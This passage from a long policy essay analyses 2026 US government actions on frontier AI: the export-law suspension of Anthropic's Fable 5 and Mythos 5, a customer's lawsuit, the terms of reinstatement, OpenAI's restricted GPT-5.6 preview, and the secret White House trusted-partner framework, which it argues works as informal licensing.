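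The government could reply that a spy could evade an order limited to a few countries by posing as a Canadian. But a spy could also pose as an American, so only a complete shutdown would have prevented evasion through false identities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted such a shutdown and knew that Anthropic could comply in no other way. As evidence, it quotes an Axios report that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The report doesn't prove that Lutnick foresaw a worldwide shutdown, but it makes Transformer's reading more likely than an accident. If that reading is right, Lutnick used an export law to recall a product from the domestic market.

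### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Few lawyers would dispute that Anthropic would be exporting Fable's weights if it sent a copy to a server in Paris. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list but did not cover the use of a model over the internet. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it stopped enforcing it. As a result, by June 2026 the department was not applying even the control on weights.

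Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights. To treat remote use as an export, the department has to show that those answers transfer something the regulations control.

For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, since someone who learns how to build a controlled device at a US firm can take that knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether there was any such release. The Bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count, because it reveals nothing. Someone who asks Fable to draft a contract learns nothing about how to build Fable. The deemed-export theory is much stronger for Anthropic's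 own foreign researchers, who may handle the weights directly.

The Bureau had also told cloud companies three times that they were not exporting in comparable cases. In response to a company's 2008 question about renting out computing power over the internet, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said its regulations did not cover the service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also said the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. In January 2011, the Bureau concluded that providers employing foreign computer staff were not making deemed exports of their customers' data (Nixon Peabody, 2011). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export when customers run finished software on the provider's servers without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought the three opinions together told cloud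 companies how to serve foreign customers without a licence. The industry relied on the opinions for the next twelve years.

The opinions help Anthropic's side less than they first appear to. The Bureau warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the facts here differ. A customer renting computers in 2009 ran its own program on its own data, and the provider could not see what the program did, whereas Fable generates the answer itself. The Bureau also noted in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software.

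The government's best legal argument probably starts from that remark. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is controlled, instructions for making it may be controlled too, whether a person or a model writes them. Sending a working attack program to someone abroad looks much more like a traditional export than letting that person ask a model questions does. But this argument supports a control on certain answers, and does not easily extend to helping a Spanish accountant with spreadsheets. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick also did not name the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

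The department could also argue that enough remote use might amount to handing over the technology, since Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models by querying them, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from the machine-readable version of a program. Programmers can do so with much effort, yet the regulations exclude the machine-readable version from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it is a good reason to monitor bulk users but not to bar a customer who sends ten prompts a day.

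The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the Bureau currently lacks this power. That is fair evidence but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

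On 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". That still seems right for the model weights and for Anthropic's foreign staff. But the case for controlling ordinary remote use is weak, and nearly all of what the order stopped was remote use.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

Six days after the order, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests the department had run, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood section 4817(b)(2)(B) to require before it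 identified the models as an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau, answered some of this before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said they need not approve an is-informed letter. His testimony explains the use of section 744.22 but doesn't clearly answer the members' question about section 4817, on which Lutnick's letter also relied.

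Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said such work is the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may both be true, since strong safeguards can have one serious flaw. Lutnick's letter contained no findings that would settle the matter.

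On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. In its complaint, Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Anthropic did not join the case.

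Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is hard to accept in full, because Fable had been on sale for three days and Legion could still use Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until that week. However, Legion's legal objection to the order doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

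Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling has been publicly reported since. The withdrawal removed the reason for an urgent injunction, and a judge may well decide that nothing is left to rule on. Legion could argue that the dispute is not over because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. If the case ends without a decision, the department will keep a power that no court has examined.

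### The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity. Reporting for Reuters, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote his warning that the department could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the detailed terms are secret and that the letter neither defines a breach nor gives Anthropic a hearing before the controls return.

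Anthropic said in its announcement that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, set up teams for joint research, and give the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing.

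The new classifier made Fable somewhat less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users, some of whom found basic biology questions blocked as well. By Anthropic's account, the reported technique had enabled only routine defensive work, so customers faced more refusals because of a technique that the company considered harmless.

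The early access is likely to matter for longer. Part of it was existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and now promised to expand that work. But it had made the earlier arrangements without facing an export order. A company can still call such cooperation voluntary, but it now knows that the government may restrict its models if it refuses. Kessler told the committee that developers were aware the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the President's June executive order. That order had set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

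### An emergency measure or an arbitrary one

The main argument for the order is that halting access by mistake would do less harm than waiting by mistake. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the government's case this way: when officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, they halt access at once and examine the technical claims afterwards. If they are wrong, customers lose a product for a while, but if they are right and wait, someone may use the model against a hospital or a power grid. Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could reverse the withdrawal in a day.

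Anthropic itself had warned on 2 June about missing safeguards, so an official who heard ten days later that researchers had found a way around the new ones had good reason to take the report seriously. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, the company refused, and the order was a last resort. Semafor reports that US officials had also worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China. That concern fits the ground Lutnick gave in his letter better than the jailbreak does.

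Anthropic disputes how serious the report was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, said that the company had reviewed the technique and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and got the same result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic is an interested party, but others can check its claim because the comparison models were on sale. If the claim is correct, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep people from finding the flaws.

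Emergency powers are for decisions officials must make before they know the facts, so it would be unfair to judge the Friday letter by tests that Anthropic finished later. Uncertainty can justify a halt of a few days, but it becomes a weaker reason with time, and Fable was off for eighteen days. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems. That reason would apply to any model of similar ability, whether or not anyone had found a way around its safeguards.

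Critics call the order arbitrary because no known standard connected the facts to the decision. The department had not published a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to sell, and it did not name a test that Fable had failed. The letter gave foreign military intelligence as the reason, while the public argument was about a jailbreak. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Lutnick then chose the hundred or so organisations that would get Mythos back first, without published criteria. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, also questioned the agency's approach. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

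The charge that the order was arbitrary seems right, even if the officials were sincere and the jailbreak was worse than Anthropic says. A short public rule could have allowed an emergency suspension for a fixed period, say ten days, after which the department would have to show its evidence to a judge or lift the suspension. Anthropic would have had little ground to resist such a rule, since its 12 June statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the decision follows a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

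Retaliation is harder to establish. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and in August a federal judge struck down that designation as unlawful punishment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the export order in June. These facts make a hostile motive believable, but the ruling concerned a different decision by a different department, and Hegseth's reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's reasons.

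Some evidence suggests that the order was not revenge for Anthropic's feud with the administration. The complaint came from Amazon, which had little reason to want to ruin Anthropic because it is a major investor in the company and supplies much of its computing. Lutnick also lifted the controls within three weeks, although a government intent on punishment could have prolonged the talks. OpenAI, which had no such feud, also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties instead of a request, but according to Sacks, this was because it had already refused one. The feud may have made Anthropic quicker to refuse and the government quicker to threaten. This is a more modest explanation than revenge and fits the known facts at least as well.

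### Effects on customers and rivals

The order interrupted service for 18 days, about fifty times the downtime that a 99.9% availability promise allows in a year. Spencer Fane notes that ordinary contracts handle an interruption of this length badly. Credits for short outages are too small to matter, and the right to end a contract usually applies only to a longer or permanent failure. The firm advises customers to add contract terms that cover suspension by government order and provide for lower fees and help moving to another model. It also suggests asking suppliers to promise prompt notice of any is-informed letter.

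Better contracts spread the loss, but to keep its software running a customer needs a second model that it has already tested. The usual advice is to use two suppliers, which works well when their failures are unrelated. Suppose each supplier has about a 10% chance in a given year of losing its newest model for several weeks. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from a single government decision that would hit both, the chance rises to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why adding a second American supplier gives a customer little protection against US government decisions.

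Older models were the better backup in June, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout and a business that could tolerate slightly worse results never had to stop work. The order most affected customers who had rebuilt their products around Fable's extra ability, and there cannot have been many of them three days after launch. A withdrawal after a year, when more customers depended on the model, would do far more damage. A cautious buyer might therefore wait some months before relying on a new release, and keep the previous model running alongside it. If many buyers did this, companies would gain less commercially from releasing a model first, which some people worried about the pace of AI development would welcome.

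Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A firm with only American employees could have resumed work under a licence rule once it had proved their nationality, but Legion would have had to separate its Canadian developers from the rest. Foreign customers can't do either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US power to restrict access a "kill switch".

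Customers who want a model that officials cannot switch off can download an open-weight one, so orders like this one benefit the developers of open-weight models. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and national security, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If an order pushed customers towards those models, it would undermine its own purpose.

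The order probably had little effect on seller concentration by the usual measure, because Anthropic kept selling its other models and customers had only eighteen days to switch sellers. For Fable and Mythos, Besanson's κ, the share of paying customers shut out, rose to 1 for two weeks. The number of people whose permission was needed fell to one, since neither Anthropic nor its customers could restore access without Lutnick's permission.

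The longer-term effect on competition may come from what a developer must do to regain the government's approval. Anthropic could lend the government technical staff and computing capacity, double its safeguards team before a launch, and negotiate daily with a cabinet department for two weeks. A developer a tenth of its size would struggle to do any of this, and eighteen days without its main product might put it out of business. If similar orders become a normal risk of releasing a frontier model, the largest companies will be the least affected.

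The order also changes what rivals might do with evidence of a flaw. Amazon had reasons to want Anthropic to succeed, but a direct competitor with the same report might take it straight to the US government without telling the developer. Some of this reporting would be good for safety, because rivals have the skill and hardware to test each other's models thoroughly. The framework for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would help officials tell serious reports from trivial ones, and it would help more if someone other than the companies being graded had the final say on the scores.

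## The White House list of trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before anyone else, and then to work with officials to choose the next users, whom the order calls "trusted partners". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in roughly this way at the end of June, before the administration had written the detailed rules. Officials finished the rules in August and kept them secret.

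### The text of the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to produce a test and a framework. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department only had to be consulted.

The test measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and both its contents and its threshold are classified. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order is slightly unclear about whether this means setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model is above it. Since the order doesn't assign the second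 task to anyone else, the NSA director probably does both.

That is a lot of discretion for one official, and the NSA is not a neutral party. It protects the government's most sensitive systems, but it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws, so it has its own use for a model that finds them. Under the order, the government's access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and confidentiality, which the framework is meant to define.

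The test is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen unless the model was also good at hacking.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the trusted partners. The order says the selection should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it gives no other criteria.

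The order gives the government up to 30 days of access before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as a period before public release, but the public gets the model only after the partners do. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait a further week or a further year after the government's 30 days. This is close to the pipeline that Leicht had outlined in May, in which the same organisations are always one generation ahead.

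The order has no provision for what happens if the government's tests find a serious danger. It gives officials no power to delay or stop a release, whereas the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release date, so it couldn't be calculated for a powerful model that a developer used only internally.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, a disclaimer that White House officials have cited ever since. Two other clauses weaken it. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority other laws give to the departments, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took his power over Anthropic from export law. His letter of 12 June therefore did not breach the text of the order, though it was hard to reconcile with its spirit. Under Section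 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought that officials had imposed a de facto licence could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

The government already tested models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which announced agreements on 5 May to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the central role to the NSA. Afterwards, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI kept testing, but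 outsiders can't compare a developer's claims with reviews that are classified.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The White House's science and technology office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick had acted three days after the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

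The preview began on Friday 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the customers were around 20 companies, all approved by the government. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), written for the Associated Press, gave the same figure and added that OpenAI had not named the companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), gives no number and describes "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds milder than approval.

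The two descriptions may refer to the same procedure. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. By that account, OpenAI nominated customers and officials could object, so a company needed the agreement of both. A company that OpenAI did not propose had no published way to apply, and no one published the criteria that officials used.

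The restriction covered three models: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, which anybody could already buy. Officials may have had some reason to include Terra, because all three models did better on a test of exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason. Still, it is hard to see how much safety they gained by holding back a model about as good as one on general sale. The classified test did not yet exist, which may be why nobody distinguished between the three.

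The case for caution was stronger for Sol. On one benchmark of security skills, OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety policy. It also admitted that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might combine the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

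That admission makes it harder to say who proposed the staged release. Altman wrote on social media that the government's request had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected to be limited to about 20 partners or to need government approval for each one. OpenAI would probably have accepted some kind of phased launch, and it was probably the government that made the terms so strict.

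OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, companies, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The point about defenders is the strongest, since twenty customers is a small group even beside the fifty or so organisations that received Mythos Preview in April. On the same Friday, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations. Roytburg and Nolan judged Sol slightly weaker than Mythos 5, so by their assessment the stronger model went to about five times as many organisations. Separate negotiations with the two companies would be more likely to produce that result than a common standard would.

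Officials reportedly wanted time for US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. This is a reasonable use of a short delay, because if the agencies find that a model can break into a widely used product, the product's maker can start fixing the flaw before the model goes on sale.

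The delay was short. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that it would go ahead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that CAISI had done the additional testing and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The three models went on general sale on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

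Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) noted that he gave no details. If the changes fixed weaknesses in the safeguards, the government's review made the model safer, which would be a good argument for repeating it. But the changes might equally have concerned the launch schedule or the government's own access. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing for the same period, so it might have made some of the improvements without the government's review.

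### A framework for invited companies

In July the administration launched a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC report based on one unnamed source, described it as a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concluded that even the lists Anthropic and OpenAI kept for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need officials' consent. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily.

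Gold Eagle looks like the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that section 2(d) of the June order called for. If so, its reported power over access goes beyond the order, which told the clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and distribute repairs, but did not mention choosing who may use a model. The report could still be right, since an office that coordinates repairs would be a natural place to keep a list of the organisations that need the tools. But a single anonymous source is weak evidence that officials took over Glasswing and Daybreak as well. In October Anthropic was still reviewing most applicants to its programme without the government, which took part only at the top tier.

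The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that a White House official spoke of engaging "many more" companies. On 4 August officials went over the finished version with staff from invited companies. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an account reproduced in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework.

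People briefed on the meetings soon described parts of the framework to reporters. The table compares the text of the order with the leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August. The leaks may be incomplete, and some details may be missing because the sources didn't remember them.

| | June order | August framework, as leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
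| Open models | No separate rule | Exempt |
| Who decides | The NSA director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | 30 days before release, with secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | Unclear |

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testers then learn more about what the public will get, since a developer may change a model's behaviour and safeguards substantially in the last weeks. But a company that has nearly finished a model has less time to fix the problems testers find, and more money depending on its launch date. Testing an early version and then the final one would serve safety better than doing either alone, though the review would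 take longer.

The framework exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed the exemption. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

Exempting open models is almost backwards from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review of an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. The exemption has two better justifications. Open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, so few of them would have reached a high threshold anyway. And the government could not expect Chinese developers to submit their models, so a review of open models would have slowed mainly American developers. The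 first justification holds only while open models remain less capable. A rule based on capability alone would have exempted today's weaker open models without committing the government to exempt stronger ones later.

Nvidia, which sells chips both to the large labs and to people who run open models, had staff in the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, though the timing doesn't show that he changed the policy.

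Even less is known about the partner list. In August Axios could not establish which organisations would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify. By September membership had become "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, so companies were competing for places without knowing how officials would award them. Companies had also lobbied for access after Anthropic's invitations in April, but Anthropic's decisions covered only its own models, whereas one government list could cover the best models of several developers. A firm left out of Glasswing could try OpenAI, but a firm left off a shared list would have to wait for general release.

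Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Semafor). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

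### The case for keeping it secret

The June order classifies the test without giving a reason. The official who defended the secrecy in August gave only a general one, that the government need not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it is unclassified. There are better arguments for secrecy. Anyone who read the test questions would learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and perhaps which American systems it considers weak. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just under it. A public list of trusted partners would give foreign spies a set of targets, since breaking into the least careful partner might be easier than breaking into OpenAI.

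These are good reasons to keep the questions and the detailed results secret. The argument for keeping the threshold secret is weaker than it looks, because the order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best able to game the threshold are also the most likely to know it. Keeping the partners' names secret is defensible, though Anthropic named eleven of its partners in April and apparently didn't think the risk was too great.

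None of this explains why the procedure should be secret. An attacker gains very little from knowing which office decides, how many days it has, what kinds of organisation may apply to be partners, or whether a company can contest a decision. The US government publishes its guidelines for granting security clearances and keeps the individual files confidential. It could treat model reviews the same way. Even the groups that protested in September accepted that officials might legitimately withhold some parts for national security. The White House has not said publicly which parts of the unclassified framework would do harm if released, so outsiders cannot properly assess its case.

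Secrecy also weakens security. Small software firms, local utilities and foreign companies that depend on American software have to prepare for new models too. If they knew that a partner stage would normally last, say, six weeks, they could plan to install fixes within that time. When the schedule is unpublished, only the defenders whom officials have told about it can use the head start.

### Licensing without a licence

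In a licensing system, a law normally forbids an activity without permission, an official grants or refuses permission, and anyone who proceeds without it faces a penalty. By this definition, Executive Order 14409 did not create a licence. OpenAI would not have broken the order by selling GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

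In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the system is voluntary in name only. Conner directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps together do. In two months, the administration used export controls to take one company's models off the market, asked a second company to restrict its launch, approved that company's customers one by one, and then allowed the full release. Conner calls the action against Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

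People with very different politics have described the arrangement as a licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called it "informal" and said it lacked consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "backdoor" licensing, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

A threat doesn't have to be very likely to work. Suppose a developer can either accept a limited preview of 13 days, as OpenAI did, or refuse and risk an order that takes the model off sale for 18 days, as happened to Fable 5. Let p be the chance of such an order. Let each day of delay before launch cost one unit, and each day of withdrawal after launch cost k units, since customers have by then begun to rely on the model. Accepting costs 13 units. Refusing costs 18 × k × p on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper whenever

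p > 13 / (18k)

If a lost day costs the same before and after launch (k = 1), the developer should give in when it thinks an order is more than 72% likely. If a day lost to withdrawal after launch costs three times as much (k = 3), the threshold falls to 24%. The values of k are invented, and the calculation assumes that a limited preview brings in no revenue, which overstates the cost of giving in. It also leaves out criminal penalties and the effect on investors, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring stock-market listings. With those included, an official could expect a developer to agree without ever mentioning export controls, even if the official would probably not use them.

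This shows only that a threat could explain OpenAI's behaviour. The company had other reasons to cooperate, since it wanted a say in the framework and may have thought that more testing was worthwhile. The labs were already cooperating before anyone used export controls against them. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". Companies in many industries accept voluntary codes because they fear something worse, and few people would call every such code a licence.

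This case stands out because Anthropic had been penalized so recently. When OpenAI launched its preview, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was two weeks old and Fable was still off the market. Altman had spoken to Lutnick about the release that Wednesday. According to David Sacks, Anthropic had received its order after refusing a request. Altman almost certainly knew about the penalty.

Conner's description is fair for June and July. The White House reply is accurate about the law but omits the reason companies comply. It also addresses a slightly different charge, since officials can truthfully say they don't approve releases while they approve the customers who get a model first. For thirteen days, the effect on a company outside the twenty was the same as if officials had not approved the release.

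The evidence is weaker for the period since August. Conner writes that the President "has assumed control over the release of powerful new frontier AI models". That goes further than the known facts, because no outsider has seen how officials treat a developer that declines the review. He also gives an example, which he acknowledges is hypothetical, of officials giving only one political party early access before an election. The example illustrates well what secret criteria would allow, but it is not evidence of abuse.

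At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the country would continue to rely on self-regulation. The agreement is some evidence against Conner's view, because a government that already controlled releases would have had less need for a moral promise. That evidence is weakened by the fact that officials still hold the export powers they used in June.

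The clearest test of whether the framework is voluntary would be for a developer to decline the review and release a model at least as capable as Sol. If the developer faced no consequences, that would support the White House's claim that it is. If an export order followed the refusal, as Sacks says one did in June, the framework would be hard to call voluntary.

An informal system gives companies less legal recourse than an open licensing system would. A mandatory licence would probably need a new law, so Congress would have to debate the criteria, and a developer who was refused could go to court. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House from Massachusetts, complained in June that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Excluded customers have even less recourse. Legion LegalTech at least had a government order to challenge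 when it lost Fable, while a firm that OpenAI left off its list in June had only a conversation between OpenAI and some officials. Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wanted lawyers to work out who outside the labs has standing to sue, and whether using a frontier model counts as protected expression under the First Amendment.

The one real advantage of an informal system is speed. Officials and OpenAI went from a request to a public launch in about two weeks, and a statutory agency with formal applications might well have taken longer. Since models improve within months, a slow but fair process could harm customers more than a quick but opaque one. But speed doesn't require secrecy, because a rule with a 30-day limit would be just as quick if it were published.

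### Whether secret rules favour the largest labs

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the President asking him to publish the framework. They included Conner's employer and ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they raised concerns about both democracy and competition, arguing that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies may "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". Smaller labs had made the same complaint in August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

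In the short run, the framework could help small developers catch up, because its burdens fall on the largest labs. Those labs have to hand over their best models, keep detailed logs and wait up to 30 days, while a developer with a weaker model can release it immediately. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. Open models are exempt whatever their size.

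The disadvantage begins when a smaller developer with a closed model gets close to the frontier. It has to guess whether its next model will be covered, because the leaked definition depends on what is "state-of-the-art", which changes whenever a rival releases something better. The order allows any developer to ask, but an answer late in development is much less useful than a rule the company can read before it raises money, signs contracts and sets a launch date. An unexpected month's delay matters little to Google but might be serious for a start-up with six months of cash. Secure storage and staff who can spend weeks in Washington also cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small company's budget.

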